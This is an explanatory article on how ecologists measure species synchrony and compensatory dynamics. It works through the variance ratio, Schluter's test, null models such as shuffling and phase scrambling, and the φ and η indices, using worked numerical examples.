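# Species synchrony: how it is measured, and why compensatory dynamics appear rare in nature

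## What it means for species to fluctuate together or to offset one another

Species synchrony is the tendency of the species living in one place to rise and fall in abundance together. In a meadow, every grass may thrive in a wet year and shrink in a dry one, so the meadow's total yield rises and falls with the rain. If instead one grass does well in the years when another does badly, the total yield hardly changes, even though the mix of plants changes a good deal. Ecologists care about the difference because much of what people get from a community of species, such as fodder or crop pollination, depends more on the total than on which species supplies it.

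*Compensatory dynamics are rare in natural ecological communities* (Houlahan, Currie and colleagues, 2007) examined 41 natural communities and found that species tended to rise and fall together. It had long seemed natural to expect species to offset one another, since those living side by side often compete for the same food, water or space. Ecologists still disagree about what the finding means. Much of the disagreement concerns the measurements, which all build on the same piece of algebra.

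### The variance of a total

In this field, a community is the set of species that observers count at one place over the same period. Repeated counts produce a community time series, a table with a row for each year (or month, or week) and a column for each species. Each cell holds a number of individuals, a weight or a percentage of ground covered. An invented example is a community of two species whose counts repeat every four years.

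| Year | Species A | Species B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 9 | 22 |
| 2 | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 22 |
| 4 | 7 | 11 | 18 |
| Mean | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Variance | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The variance of a series is the average squared distance of its values from their mean. Species A's counts lie 3, 1, −1 and −3 away from its mean of 10, and the squares 9, 1, 1 and 9 average 5. Species B also has a variance of 5. (These figures divide by the number of years. Statistical software often divides by one less, which here would raise every variance and covariance by a third and leave the comparisons between them as they are.)

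Covariance measures whether two series tend to be above or below their means at the same time. It is the average, over all years, of A's distance from its mean multiplied by B's distance from its mean. B's distances are −1, −3, 3 and 1, so in this example the product is −3 every year, and the covariance is −3. Correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations (the square roots of the variances), which puts it on a scale from −1 to 1, whatever the units. Here it is −3/5, or −0.6.

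Covariance depends on how far each species' count is from its own mean, not on how the count changed from the previous year. Both species in the table decline between years 1 and 2 and again between years 3 and 4, but their covariance is negative because whenever one is above its mean, the other is below.

The total for any year strays from its own mean by exactly the sum of the distances by which the species stray from theirs. Write a and b for the distances of A and B in a given year. The total's squared distance is then (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab, and averaging over the years turns the three terms into two variances and twice a covariance:

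var(total) = var(A) + var(B) + 2 cov(A, B) = 5 + 5 + 2(−3) = 4.

With more species the square of the sum contains one squared term for each species and two copies of the product for each pair. For S species with abundances x₁ to x_S, therefore,

var(total) = Σ var(xᵢ) + 2 Σ cov(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where the first sum runs over all species and the second over all pairs, each taken once. This is the variance identity. The derivation uses no biology and holds for any table of numbers, so rain, predators or competition can alter the variance of the total only by altering one or both of these sums.

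If the second sum, that of the covariances, is positive, the species are synchronous, and the variance of the total is greater than the sum of their separate variances. If it is negative, as in the table, the community shows compensatory dynamics, in which some species repeatedly rise as others fall. Species that fluctuate independently have covariances of zero in the long run, but in any short record chance will make the sum slightly positive or negative.

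Covariances between species can sum to zero even when the species are not independent, because positive covariances within one group may cancel negative ones elsewhere, as Gonzalez and Loreau (2009) point out in *The Causes and Consequences of Compensatory Dynamics in Ecological Communities*. They also object to equating compensatory dynamics with a negative sum. Their wider definition requires only that at least two species respond in opposite ways to a changing environment, and a stronger influence on the whole community may hide that response in the covariances. Most statistics in use nonetheless start from the sum.

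### Why a steady total is weak evidence of offsetting

A community's stability is usually measured as the mean of its total divided by the standard deviation of that total. In the example, stability is 20/2, or 10, while either species alone would have a stability of 10/√5, or about 4.5. The results below keep both variances at 5 and change only the covariance.

| Covariance of A and B | Variance of the total | Stability |
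|---|---|---|
| 5 (perfect synchrony) | 20 | 4.5 |
| 0 (independence) | 10 | 6.3 |
| −3 (the example) | 4 | 10 |
| −5 (a constant total) | 0 | no finite value |

Perfectly synchronous species are no steadier together than apart. Independent species are steadier together, even though they don't offset one another. Their good and bad years fall at different times, so some of the variation cancels by chance. This is statistical averaging, in which adding up imperfectly correlated parts steadies the total. Even a correlation of 0.5 between A and B would raise the stability of the pair to 5.2. If S independent species all have the same mean and variance, their total is √S times as stable as any one of them. Nine independent species with A's mean and variance would have a stability of 13.4, higher than that of the two offsetting species in the table.

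Doak, Bigger and colleagues (1998), in *The statistical inevitability of stability-diversity relationships in community ecology*, applied this reasoning to field studies that had found species-rich communities to be steadier. They argued that, on measures of this kind, averaging makes stability essentially always rise with the number of species. Gonzalez and Loreau are more guarded, since the gain depends on how variance grows with abundance, how unequal the species are and how similarly they respond to the environment. Adding a species can even lower stability, as when an independent third species with a mean of 10 and a variance of 100 joins A and B and stability drops from 10 to 2.9. A community can also be steady simply because one steady species makes up most of it. Picó, Almaraz and Godoy (2026), in *Species Accumulation Stabilizes the Synchronous Responses to the Environment of Vertebrate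 Communities*, list this as a separate route to stability, alongside averaging and compensatory dynamics.

According to Thibaut and Connolly (2012), in *Understanding diversity–stability relationships*, there is now broad agreement that the variance identity does not separate the effect of averaging, as the sum of variances, from the effect of competition, as the sum of covariances. One reason is that, in the models Gonzalez and Loreau review, stronger competition makes covariances more negative and also makes each species more variable. If stronger competition between A and B changed their covariance from −3 to −6 and raised each species' variance from 5 to 8, the variance of the total would be 8 + 8 − 12, which is still 4.

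### Replacement after a lasting change, and synchrony across places

Gonzalez and Loreau distinguish compensation from compensatory dynamics by the kind of disturbance, though many authors have used the terms loosely. Compensation is a community's adjustment to a lasting change, such as the acidification of a lake or the removal of a species, in which some species decline permanently and others take their place. Compensatory dynamics are a response to continual short-lived disturbances, and involve repeated phases of growth and decline.

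Compensation and compensatory dynamics can each occur without the other, as the two-species example shows. Suppose a lasting change lowers A's average by 4. If B's average rises by 4 and the yearly fluctuations stay the same, the total is still 22, 18, 22, 18, and the community has both compensation and compensatory dynamics. If B's average stays the same, the total drops to 18, 14, 18, 14. The species still offset each other from year to year, but B has not made up for A's decline. Now suppose B had always moved in step with A, so that both counted 13, 11, 9, 7 before the change. If B's average rises by 4, the total is 26, 22, 18, 14 before and after the change. Its average holds while it swings widely, which is compensation with synchronous fluctuations. If B's average stays the same, the total falls to 22, 18, 14, 10, so it is lower on average and still swings widely.

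Compensation in the field can take a long time to appear. Gonzalez and Loreau describe an experiment in the Arizona desert in which researchers removed three dominant species of kangaroo rat. None of the resident rodents made up the loss. Some twenty years later, a pocket mouse colonised the plots and used about 66% as much energy as the kangaroo rats had. In two skate fisheries of the northeast Atlantic, two species disappeared and three large ones declined, yet the combined catch stayed stable because smaller skates increased. Gonzalez and Loreau's clearest laboratory example of compensatory dynamics is a pair of diatoms (single-celled algae) that competed for silica while the temperature oscillated. The two rose and fell in repeated cycles, out of step with each other.

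The distinction between species replacement and fluctuation depends on the length of the record. A replacement that looks permanent after ten years may turn out to be half of one cycle in a fifty-year record. Gonzalez and Loreau describe the two as manifestations of the same process at different scales.

Ecologists who study single populations use "synchrony" differently. Spatial synchrony means that one species fluctuates together across several places, whereas the synchrony discussed so far concerns several species in one place. The algebra is the same, with places as the columns of the table, but some of the causes differ. *The spatial synchrony of species richness and its relationship to ecosystem stability*, by Walter, Shoemaker and colleagues, lists three causes of spatial synchrony: individuals moving between places, weather that several places share, and interaction with another species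 that is itself synchronous across them. The danger also differs, because a species that becomes scarce everywhere at once has no thriving population left from which migrants could restore the others.

### Competition, the environment and a fixed total

Houlahan and colleagues asked whether competition for a limited resource or environmental forcing, such as changes in rainfall or temperature, drives year-to-year change within a community. If seeds are scarce and one rodent species eats more of them, fewer remain for the rest, so a rise in one species should bring falls in others and make the covariances negative. A drought that harms every plant in a meadow makes them all decline together, so the covariances are positive.

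Changes in the environment can also cause species to offset one another. Barraquand, Picoche and colleagues (2022), in *Looking for compensation at multiple scales in a wetland bird community*, give the example of species with different preferred temperatures. As the temperature changes, different species do best at different times, so the community's make-up shifts while its total may stay about the same. A strong shared driver can also synchronise species that compete strongly. The sign of the summed covariances therefore does not, on its own, show whether species compete.

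Competition is most tightly linked to negative covariance under the zero-sum assumption, which holds that the total number of individuals in a community stays fixed. The assumption is prominent in the ecologist Stephen Hubbell's neutral theory, which treats individuals of all species as having the same chances of birth and death. Ernest, Brown and colleagues explain the reasoning in *Zero Sum, the Niche, and Metacommunities* (2008). Some resource limits the size of the whole community, so as long as the supply of that resource stays constant, any species can increase only if others decrease. A fixed total has zero variance, so by the variance identity the covariances must sum to minus half the sum of the variances. In the example, B's counts would have to be 7, 9, 11, 13 when A's are 13, 11, 9, 7, giving a covariance of −5.

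If a community's total is fixed, negative covariance follows from arithmetic, whatever the species are like, so Houlahan and colleagues could treat it as a test of that assumption. But real communities seldom have a fixed total, as Picó and colleagues note. Even when the food supply is fixed, the number of animals can vary because, as Ernest and colleagues stress, the same supply can feed a few large animals or many small ones.

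### How negative the correlations can be

Two species can be perfectly negatively correlated. Three cannot all be, since if B always moves against A, and C always moves against A, then B and C move together. The general limit follows from the variance identity and the fact that no variance is negative. First divide each species' distances from its mean by its standard deviation, so that every species has a variance of 1 and every covariance becomes a correlation. There are S(S − 1)/2 pairs, so if r is the average correlation over all pairs, the variance of the sum of these rescaled series is

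S + S(S − 1) r ≥ 0, and therefore r ≥ −1/(S − 1).

The lowest correlation that every pair of species in a community can share is −1 for two species, −0.5 for three, −0.1 for eleven, and about −0.02 for fifty. When Picó and colleagues simulated strongly compensatory communities as a benchmark, they gave every pair a correlation of nine-tenths of this limit, which is −0.018 for fifty species. A correlation that small between two species would be impossible to tell from zero in any ordinary field record.

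The limit applies to the average correlation, and single pairs can be much more negatively correlated. For example, ten species with equal variances could form two groups of five, with the members of each group moving in perfect step and the groups moving exactly against each other. Of the 45 pairs, 25 would then have a correlation of −1 and 20 a correlation of +1. The average would be −5/45, or −1/9, the lowest value possible for ten species. The community's total would never change, even though nearly half the pairs are perfectly synchronous.

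Positive correlation has no comparable limit, since any number of species can all have a correlation of +1 with one another, so synchrony can raise the variance of the total by more than offsetting can lower it. Among fifty species with equal variances, an average correlation of just 0.1 makes the variance of the total 5.9 times what it would be under independence, whereas offsetting can at most reduce it to zero.

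Unequal variability also limits how well species can offset one another. Barraquand and colleagues observe that if one species fluctuates more than all the others combined, the others cannot fully cancel its fluctuations, even if they all move against it. If that species has a standard deviation of 5 and the others combined have a standard deviation of 2, the standard deviation of the total cannot fall below 3.

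## The variance ratio and how it is tested

The simplest way to turn the variance identity into a measurement is to divide the variance of the total by the sum of the species' own variances. The result is the variance ratio (VR):

VR = var(total) / Σ var(xᵢ) = 1 + 2 Σ cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) / Σ var(xᵢ).

The variance ratio (VR) is above 1 if the sum of the covariances is positive (synchrony), below 1 if it is negative (compensatory dynamics), and 1 if it is zero. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *A new variance ratio metric to detect the timescale of compensatory dynamics*, credit the ratio to Peterson (1975) and Schluter (1984). Schluter also gave a way to test whether a ratio differs from 1 by more than chance would produce, in *A variance test for detecting species associations, with some example applications*.

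For species A and B, the total has a variance of 4 and the two species' variances sum to 10, so VR = 4/10 = 0.4. The total has 40% of the variance it would have if the covariance were zero and each species' variance were unchanged. Zhao and colleagues express the same relation using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, or the inverse of stability. The total's squared coefficient of variation is VR times what it would be if the species were independent. For A and B, this is 0.4 × 0.025 = 0.01, so the total is 1/√0.4, or about 1.6, times as stable as it would be if the species were independent.

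A VR of 0.4 does not mean that the total is steady. If A and B deviated twice as far from their means every year, VR would still be 0.4, but stability would fall from 10 to 5. Neither VR nor the sign of the covariances identifies a cause. With only four years of data, VR may also differ from 1 by chance.

### Schluter's test

Schluter's test starts from a table of species by samples. The samples may be places rather than years, and the cells may record only whether a species was present. The question is then whether species tend to occur in the same samples. A species found in a fraction p of the samples has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 if it occurs in half of them and 0.09 if it occurs in nine-tenths. The total for each sample is its number of species. For such data, the R Documentation page for the function *sp.assoc* gives VR as the variance of the number of species per sample,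 divided by the sum of p(1 − p) over all species. When the cells hold abundances and the samples are successive years, the calculation is the same as the earlier one for A and B.

The two versions can give quite different answers on the same community. A and B are present in all four years, so the presence-or-absence version would divide zero by zero. Dormann cautions in *V.ratio* that the R function of that name converts abundances into presences and absences before calculating anything.

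To test whether species vary independently, Schluter multiplied the ratio by the number of samples, N, to get W = N × VR. To calculate W directly, take each sample's squared distance from the mean total, divide it by the sum of the species' variances, and add up the results. If the species are independent, that sum of variances is also the expected variance of the total, so each term is a squared distance measured in standard deviations and averages about 1. If the samples are also independent of one another and the totals roughly normal, W approximately follows a chi-square distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of squared independent standard normal variables. W is usually compared with a chi-square distribution with N degrees of freedom, meaning N variables in the sum, although N − 1 is more exact because the mean comes from the same data.

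With 20 samples, independent species should have a W between 10.9 and 31.4 nine times in ten, which corresponds to a VR between 0.54 and 1.57. For A and B, W is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. A chi-square variable with four degrees of freedom is 1.6 or less about 19% of the time, so the four years of data are not good evidence that the two species offset each other.

McCulloch (1985), in *Variance Tests for Species Association*, connected these tests to standard statistical ones and warned that they respond to differences between samples, which in some cases have nothing to do with interactions between species. For presence-absence data, (N − 1) × VR is identical to Cochran's Q, a statistic for testing whether several treatments succeed equally often on the same subjects. Here the samples are the treatments and the species are the subjects, so a large value shows that some samples contain more species than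 others. Better soil, larger plots or a more diligent observer could cause that. Likewise, in a series of annual counts, a single year in which the team searched for twice as long would tend to raise VR even if the species were independent.

Competition can raise or lower the ratio, as Dormann notes. Suppose a strong competitor occupies half the samples and keeps out ten weaker species, all of which occur in every sample of the other half. Each sample then holds either one species or ten, so the number of species has a variance of 4.5², or 20.25. Each of the eleven species has a variance of 0.25, and these sum to 2.75, so VR is 7.4. This indicates strong positive association, even though competition explains every absence. The ratio is high because the 45 pairs of weaker species, which always occur together, outweigh the ten pairs that include the strong competitor, which never do.

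### Shuffling the years

The chi-square reference assumes that the samples are independent of one another, and successive years seldom are. One alternative is to build the reference from the data with a null model, a rule for generating the values that VR would take if the species were unrelated. The most direct null model shuffles the years:

1. Calculate VR for the real record.
2. Put each species' values into a random order, separately from those of the other species.
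3. Calculate VR for the shuffled table.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 999.
5. Find the share of all the values, the real one included, that are at least as low as the real one (or at least as high, in a test for synchrony). By convention, a share below 0.05 counts as significant.

Shuffling leaves each species' variance unchanged, so only the covariances differ between shuffles. For A and B, only the order of B relative to A matters, and four values can be ordered in 24 ways. Five of these orders give a VR of 0.4 or less, so the p-value is 5/24, or 0.21, close to the chi-square result.

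Shuffling breaks the link between species, as it should, but Gonzalez and Loreau point out that it also destroys each species' autocorrelation, the resemblance of a series to its own recent past. Populations often change slowly because many individuals survive from one year to the next. An invented record of two such species illustrates the problem.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
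| Species C | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| Species D | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |

The total is 20 every year, so VR is 0. D's eight values have 2,520 distinguishable orders, and only one keeps the total constant, so shuffling gives a p-value of about 0.0004. But almost all of those orders jump from year to year, which neither species does. Each species made one slow swing in eight years, and two unrelated slow swings will run in opposite directions far more often than once in 2,520 records.

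Longer records have the same problem in a milder form. Suppose two independent species have equal variances, and each has a correlation of 0.8 between one year and the next that fades steadily over longer gaps. By a standard approximation, about one thirty-year record in seven would have a VR of 0.6 or less by chance, but a shuffling test would estimate that chance at roughly one in sixty. Gonzalez and Loreau stress that this leads to false reports of compensatory dynamics, but shuffling exaggerates the evidence for synchrony just as much.

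### Null models that keep the autocorrelation

A cyclic shift moves a species' whole series along by a random number of years, with values that run off the end returning to the beginning. This changes the series' timing relative to the other species but keeps its shape. Shifting D relative to C gives eight possible alignments.

| Years by which D shifts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
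| VR | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.7 | 2 | 1.7 | 1 | 0.3 |

One of the eight alignments gives a VR as low as the real one, so the p-value is 0.125 rather than 0.0004. The VR averages 1 over the eight alignments, as it does over all the shuffled orders, but values far from 1 are now common.

The same table supports a remark by Gonzalez and Loreau that even small differences in timing make a total more stable. With a shift of four years, C and D rise and fall at the same time and VR is 2. With a shift of three, they are one year apart and VR drops to 1.7. The total varies less, but the two species still count as synchronous.

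Cyclic shifts work badly with few species and short records. Two species recorded for eight years have only eight possible alignments, so no result can reach the 0.05 level. Reaching it with two species takes at least twenty years of data. Ten species recorded for eight years have about 134 million alignments. Shifting also joins the end of a series to its beginning, which can create a jump in abundance that never happened, especially if the species rose or declined throughout the record.

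Phase scrambling, which Gonzalez and Loreau describe as an alternative to shuffling, avoids whole-year steps. Any evenly spaced series is a sum of sine waves with different cycle lengths, each with an amplitude (its height) and a phase (the position of its peaks). The procedure keeps the amplitudes of each species' waves, draws new phases at random for each species separately, and adds the waves up again. The amplitudes determine the variance and the autocorrelation, so the new series fluctuates as slowly as the old one, but its highs and lows fall at different times. An eight-year wave accounts for 99.5% of the variance of C and of D, so scrambling them amounts to shifting each by a random fraction of eight years. About one scrambled pair in ten has a VR below 0.05.

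Phase scrambling does not assume any particular form of autocorrelation, but it does assume that a species behaves in much the same way throughout the record. It works poorly for sudden outbreaks. A plankton bloom lasting a few weeks appears in the data only because many of the waves that make up the series peak at the same moment, and randomizing their phases spreads the bloom across the whole series.

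Solow and Duplisea (2007) applied this test to the biomass of fish stocks on Georges Bank, a fishing ground off New England. According to Gonzalez and Loreau, a test that ignored autocorrelation would have wrongly indicated significant compensatory dynamics. The two tests use the same data and variance ratio but different null models. The corrected test gave no significant evidence that the stocks offset one another, but they may still have done so, because even strong offsetting is hard to tell from chance in a short record of slowly changing populations.

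Spatial samples raise the same difficulty, because neighbouring plots resemble each other much as successive years do. *A new method for detecting species associations with spatially autocorrelated data* (1998) introduced a test whose null model keeps the characteristics of each species' spatial pattern, and illustrated it with ground plants in a eucalyptus forest near Canberra.

All of these procedures use independence as the baseline. Some theorists dispute that choice because a neutral model in which community size can vary predicts positive covariances instead.

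### Cancelling groups, dominant species and the number of species

Even with a suitable null model, a VR of 1 need not mean that species are independent, since synchronous and compensatory groups can cancel out. Suppose species E and F join C and D, and both have counts of 11, 13, 13, 11, 9, 7, 7, 9. E and F are perfectly synchronous, C and D offset each other perfectly, and neither pair is correlated with the other. The four variances sum to 20. The combined count of C and D never changes, so all the variance of the total comes from E and F. It is also 20, which makes VR exactly 1. Calculating the correlation of every pair would reveal both the synchrony and the compensation.

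Synchrony on one timescale can also cancel offsetting on another in the same group of species. Zhao and colleagues built five artificial series, each the sum of a small three-year wave that all five shared and a larger ten-year wave with its own random timing. VR was 1.06, which suggests neither synchrony nor offsetting, although the species were perfectly synchronized on the three-year cycle. Their timescale-specific variance ratio separates the fast fluctuations from the slow ones.

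A single abundant species can largely determine the ratio, because each species counts according to its variance. If two species fluctuate by the same percentage, the one that is ten times as abundant has a hundred times the variance. For example, a community might have one species with a standard deviation of 20 and nine others, independent of the first, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the nine move in perfect step, VR is 1.18. If they offset one another so that their combined total never changes, VR is 0.98. For the nine alone, VR would be 9 in the first case and 0 in the second.

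The unit of measurement matters for the same reason. If each individual of species B weighs ten times as much as an individual of A, then switching from counts to weight multiplies B's variance by 100 and the covariance by 10. VR rises from 0.4 to 0.88, although the number of animals and the correlation of −0.6 are unchanged. Both values are correct, because one describes the steadiness of the number of animals and the other that of their combined weight. Dividing each series by its standard deviation would give every species equal weight, but then the counts of rare species, which tend to be the least reliable, would matter as much as those of common ones. The sum would also no longer measure an amount available to grazers or harvesters.

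The maximum value of VR depends on the community. VR is greatest when all species are perfectly positively correlated, and it then equals the square of their summed standard deviations divided by the sum of their variances. If S species have equal variances, VR equals 1 + (S − 1)r, where r is the average correlation over all pairs, so its maximum is S.

| Average correlation between species | VR, 2 species | VR, 10 species | VR, 50 species |
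|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.45 | 3.45 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 10.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 50 |

The lowest possible value is 0 in all three communities. The species in a fifty-species meadow with a VR of 3.45 are less strongly correlated than those in a pair with a VR of 1.2. If a researcher averages the ratios of communities with different numbers of species, or plots them against the number of species, part of the pattern will come from the way the ratio is calculated.

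Unequal variances lower the maximum VR. For the ten species with one dominant member, the maximum is 29²/409, or about 2.06, compared with 10 if their variances were equal. A VR of 2 would therefore mean almost perfect synchrony in the community with a dominant species, but an average correlation of only 0.11 in the community with equal variances.

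## The Loreau–de Mazancourt index and the correlation index

Dividing each community's variance ratio by the largest value it could have reached makes ratios from different communities easier to compare. The result is the synchrony index φ, which the ecologists Michel Loreau and Claire de Mazancourt introduced in 2008. Gonzalez and Loreau give it as

φ = var(total) / (Σ sd(xᵢ))²,

where sd(xᵢ) is the standard deviation of species i and the sum runs over all species.

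The denominator is the largest variance the total could have if each species kept its own variance. Each pair of species adds twice its covariance to the variance of the total, and because no correlation exceeds 1, that is at most 2 sd(xᵢ) sd(xⱼ). If every pair adds that much, the variance of the total is

Σ sd(xᵢ)² + 2 Σ sd(xᵢ) sd(xⱼ) = (Σ sd(xᵢ))².

All pairs can reach this limit at once. Species A and B both have a standard deviation of √5, so the maximum variance of their total is (2√5)², or 20. The actual variance is 4, so φ = 4/20 = 0.2.

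The link to the variance ratio comes from multiplying and dividing by the sum of the variances:

φ = VR × Σ var(xᵢ) / (Σ sd(xᵢ))².

For A and B, this is 0.4 × 10/20, again 0.2. The fraction on the right depends on how much each species fluctuates but not on whether they fluctuate together. It equals 1/S if all S species have the same variance, and it approaches 1 if a single species accounts for nearly all the variation. A VR of 2 therefore corresponds to a φ of 0.2 for ten species with equal variances, but to 0.97 for the ten-species community with one dominant member.

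Shuffling, cyclic shifts and phase scrambling all leave each species' variance unchanged, so within one community φ is VR times a constant. A test of φ against any of these null models therefore gives the same p-value as a test of VR.

Thibaut and Connolly prefer φ to the average correlation between pairs because some correlations affect the total more than others. Suppose three species have standard deviations of 10, 10 and 1, and one pair has a correlation of 0.9 while the other two pairs have correlations of zero. The average correlation is 0.3 whichever pair is correlated. But φ is 0.86 if the two more variable species are correlated, and 0.50 if the correlated pair includes the least variable one.

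Although φ runs from 0 to 1, some communities cannot reach 0. In the community where one species has a standard deviation of 20 and the other nine each have a standard deviation of 1, the nine can at best reduce the standard deviation of the total to 11, so φ cannot fall below 0.14.

### From the variability of species to the variability of the total

Much of φ's usefulness comes from an identity that Thibaut and Connolly derived. Taking the square root of the definition gives sd(total) = √φ × Σ sd(xᵢ). Dividing both sides by the mean of the total, m, turns the left side into the total's coefficient of variation (CV). On the right, each term sd(xᵢ)/m equals (mᵢ/m) × (sd(xᵢ)/mᵢ), where mᵢ is the mean of species i. That is the species' share of the total multiplied by its own CV, so

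CV(total) = √φ × Σ (mᵢ/m) CV(xᵢ).

The sum is the average CV of the species, weighted by abundance. A and B each have a CV of 0.224, so the average is also 0.224. Multiplying this by √φ, which is 0.447, gives 0.1, the same as the total's standard deviation of 2 divided by its mean of 20. Like the variance identity, this relationship holds for any table of abundances. Since φ is never more than 1, the total's CV is never higher than the weighted average CV of the species.

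A total can be steady because its species are steady or because they fluctuate out of step, and the identity quantifies both effects. When the highly variable third species from the earlier example joins A and B, the total's CV rises from 0.1 to 0.34. The average species CV rises by a factor of 2.16 and √φ by a factor of 1.58, which multiply to give the 3.4-fold increase. The third species therefore increases the total's CV more through its own variability than through its effect on synchrony.

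Thibaut and Connolly use the same reasoning to explain an odd result from patches of boreal forest, where communities with more species were less stable. Correlations between species were large and positive there, so φ probably changed little with the number of species. Species fluctuated more in the richer patches, so the total did too.

In *Species Richness and the Temporal Stability of Biomass Production*, Gross, Cardinale and colleagues (2014) reanalysed 27 experiments that grew grassland plants or algae with different numbers of species. In grassland, total biomass was steadier on average in plots with more species, although the average species fluctuated more in richer plots in all 15 experiments with records of individual species. By the identity, φ must generally have been lower in the richer plots.

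The weights in the average can change a study's conclusion. *Reconciling links between diversity and population stability* (2026) analysed more than 8,000 permanent vegetation plots on five continents and found that diversity was associated with less stable populations when the measure of population stability weighted species by abundance rather than equally. The two averages can differ widely. Suppose a common species has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and a rare one has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Their CVs are 0.1 and 1, so the plain average is 0.55 and the weighted average is 0.11. Only the weighted average fits the identity. Gross and colleagues also weighted by abundance, for the practical reason that very rare species tended to have large CVs that were probably artefacts of measurement error.

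### Why φ falls as a community gains species

If S species have equal variances and an average correlation of r, VR is 1 + (S − 1)r and its maximum is S, so

φ = 1/S + r(1 − 1/S).

For independent species, r is zero and φ = 1/S, so φ is 0.5 for two species, 0.1 for ten and 0.02 for fifty. Thibaut and Connolly describe φ as independent of diversity, which is true of its range but not of its value for independent species. These values are low because fluctuations average out, which makes the total of fifty independent species very steady compared with its parts. But a reader who takes 0 to mean offsetting and 1 to mean synchrony could easily mistake a φ of 0.1 for strong offsetting, when it may be only averaging.

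Unequal variances also change the value of φ expected for independent species. Ten independent species have a φ of 0.1 if their variances are equal, but 0.49 if one has a standard deviation of 20 and the rest have 1.

If species are weakly and positively correlated, φ falls towards r rather than towards zero as species are added. Thibaut and Connolly found two studies that had measured how φ changes with the number of species. In one, φ fell from about 0.55 with two species to about 0.1 with sixty, and a constant correlation of 0.1 predicts 0.55 and 0.12. In the other, it fell from about 0.6 with two species to about 0.3 with eight, and a constant correlation of 0.2 predicts those same values. Both declines could therefore occur without species being less correlated in richer communities.

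This weakens one inference by Gross and colleagues. They reason that if richness steadies the total while making individual species more variable, correlations between species must decline as richness rises. The identity requires only that φ declines, which can happen while the correlations stay the same. Their direct evidence on correlations, which uses a different index, is stronger.

Many studies report asynchrony, 1 − φ, instead of φ. *Environmental Factors Can Have Opposite Biodiversity Influences on the Community Temporal Stability* (2025), a four-year study of aquatic plots at different water depths, uses an index of this kind and interprets it as the degree to which species respond differently to environmental change. Two independent species with equal variances have an asynchrony of 0.5, and fifty such species have an asynchrony of 0.98. Averaging alone should therefore produce a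 positive relationship between richness and asynchrony.

### The correlation index η

Gross and colleagues wanted a measure with the same value for independent species however many there are. The average correlation between pairs is zero under independence, but its lower limit, −1/(S − 1), depends on the number of species. They avoided the problem by comparing each species with all the others combined:

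η = (1/S) Σ corr(xᵢ, total − xᵢ).

The correlation index η is the average of each species' correlation, across years, with the total of all the other species. With only two species, both correlations are between A and B. Each is −0.6, so η = −0.6.

If the total never changes, any rise in one species coincides with an equal fall in the others combined, so every correlation is −1 and so is η. If all species move in perfect step, η is 1. If species fluctuate independently, η is zero in the long run, whatever their number and variances, though chance will make it differ from zero in a short record.

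Gross and colleagues used η to test whether living together changes how species fluctuate. For 10 grassland and 11 algal experiments, they calculated η for the species growing together in the richest mixtures and for the same species growing alone. η was lower in the mixtures in 20 of the 21 experiments. In the seven grassland experiments with at least four years of data, it averaged 0.37 for species growing alone and 0.00 for species growing together. For algae, the averages were 0.54 and 0.34. Because each comparison involves the same number of species, the effect of richness on the index cannot explain the difference.

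Gross and colleagues conclude that interactions between species generate compensatory dynamics, but this depends on using the species grown alone as the baseline. The η of zero in the grassland mixtures is what independent species would give, so on average the species did not offset one another through negative covariance. The interactions seem to have removed the synchrony that the same species showed when grown apart. Gross and colleagues also warn that measurement error affects small populations most and weakens their measured correlations. If species are scarcer in mixtures than alone, some of the drop in η may come from measurement error rather than competition.

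The plain average gives a rare species as much influence on η as a common one. Blüthgen and colleagues (2016) instead weighted each correlation by the species' share of total abundance:

η (weighted) = Σ (mᵢ/m) corr(xᵢ, total − xᵢ).

With two species, both correlations are the same, so the weights make no difference. With more species, the weights can change the sign. In the earlier example, species C and D offset each other perfectly, while E and F move in perfect step and are uncorrelated with C and D. For the four together, VR is 1 and φ is 0.25, exactly as for four independent species, but η is 0.28. C and D each have a correlation of −0.45 with the rest, while E and F each have a correlation of 1. C and D sum to a constant, so they don't affect the correlations for E and F.

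Doubling all the counts of C and D lowers VR to 0.4, since more of the variation cancels, but η is still positive, at 0.15. The weighted version is −0.14. Both signs are correct. They differ because the two abundant species move against the rest of the community, while the other two move with it.

### Three communities compared

The two indices can give very different values for simple communities. In the table, all species in the first and third cases have equal means and variances. The second case has a dominant species with a standard deviation of 20 and a partner with a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is −0.6, the same as between A and B.

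| Community | VR | φ | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent species | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Dominant species with a small, negatively correlated partner | 0.94 | 0.85 | −0.6 |
| Fifty species, every pair correlated at 0.1 | 5.9 | 0.12 | 0.29 |

The weighted η is the same as the plain one in all three cases.

For the ten independent species, VR and η both equal their values for independence. φ is low because averaging makes the total less variable, so its CV is about a third (√0.10) of the average species' CV.

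In the second community, the partner moves against the dominant species as consistently as B moves against A, so η is −0.6 in both communities. But the partner is too small to offset much of the dominant species' fluctuation, so φ is 0.85 instead of 0.2. Even if the correlation, and therefore η, were −1, φ would still be 0.82, so an η of −1 doesn't guarantee a steady total. Switching A and B from counts to weight, which raised VR from 0.4 to 0.88, also raises φ from 0.2 to 0.74 but leaves η at −0.6.

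The third community has the highest VR of the three and nearly the lowest φ. Its weak correlations remove much of the benefit of having fifty species, but the total's CV is still only 34% of the average species' CV. Someone who looked only at φ might call this community asynchronous, while someone using only VR might call it strongly synchronous.

η has a fixed value for independent species, but its value for correlated species still depends on richness. The next table shows this for species with equal variances and a correlation of 0.1 between every pair.

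| Number of species | VR | φ | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 5.9 | 0.12 | 0.29 |

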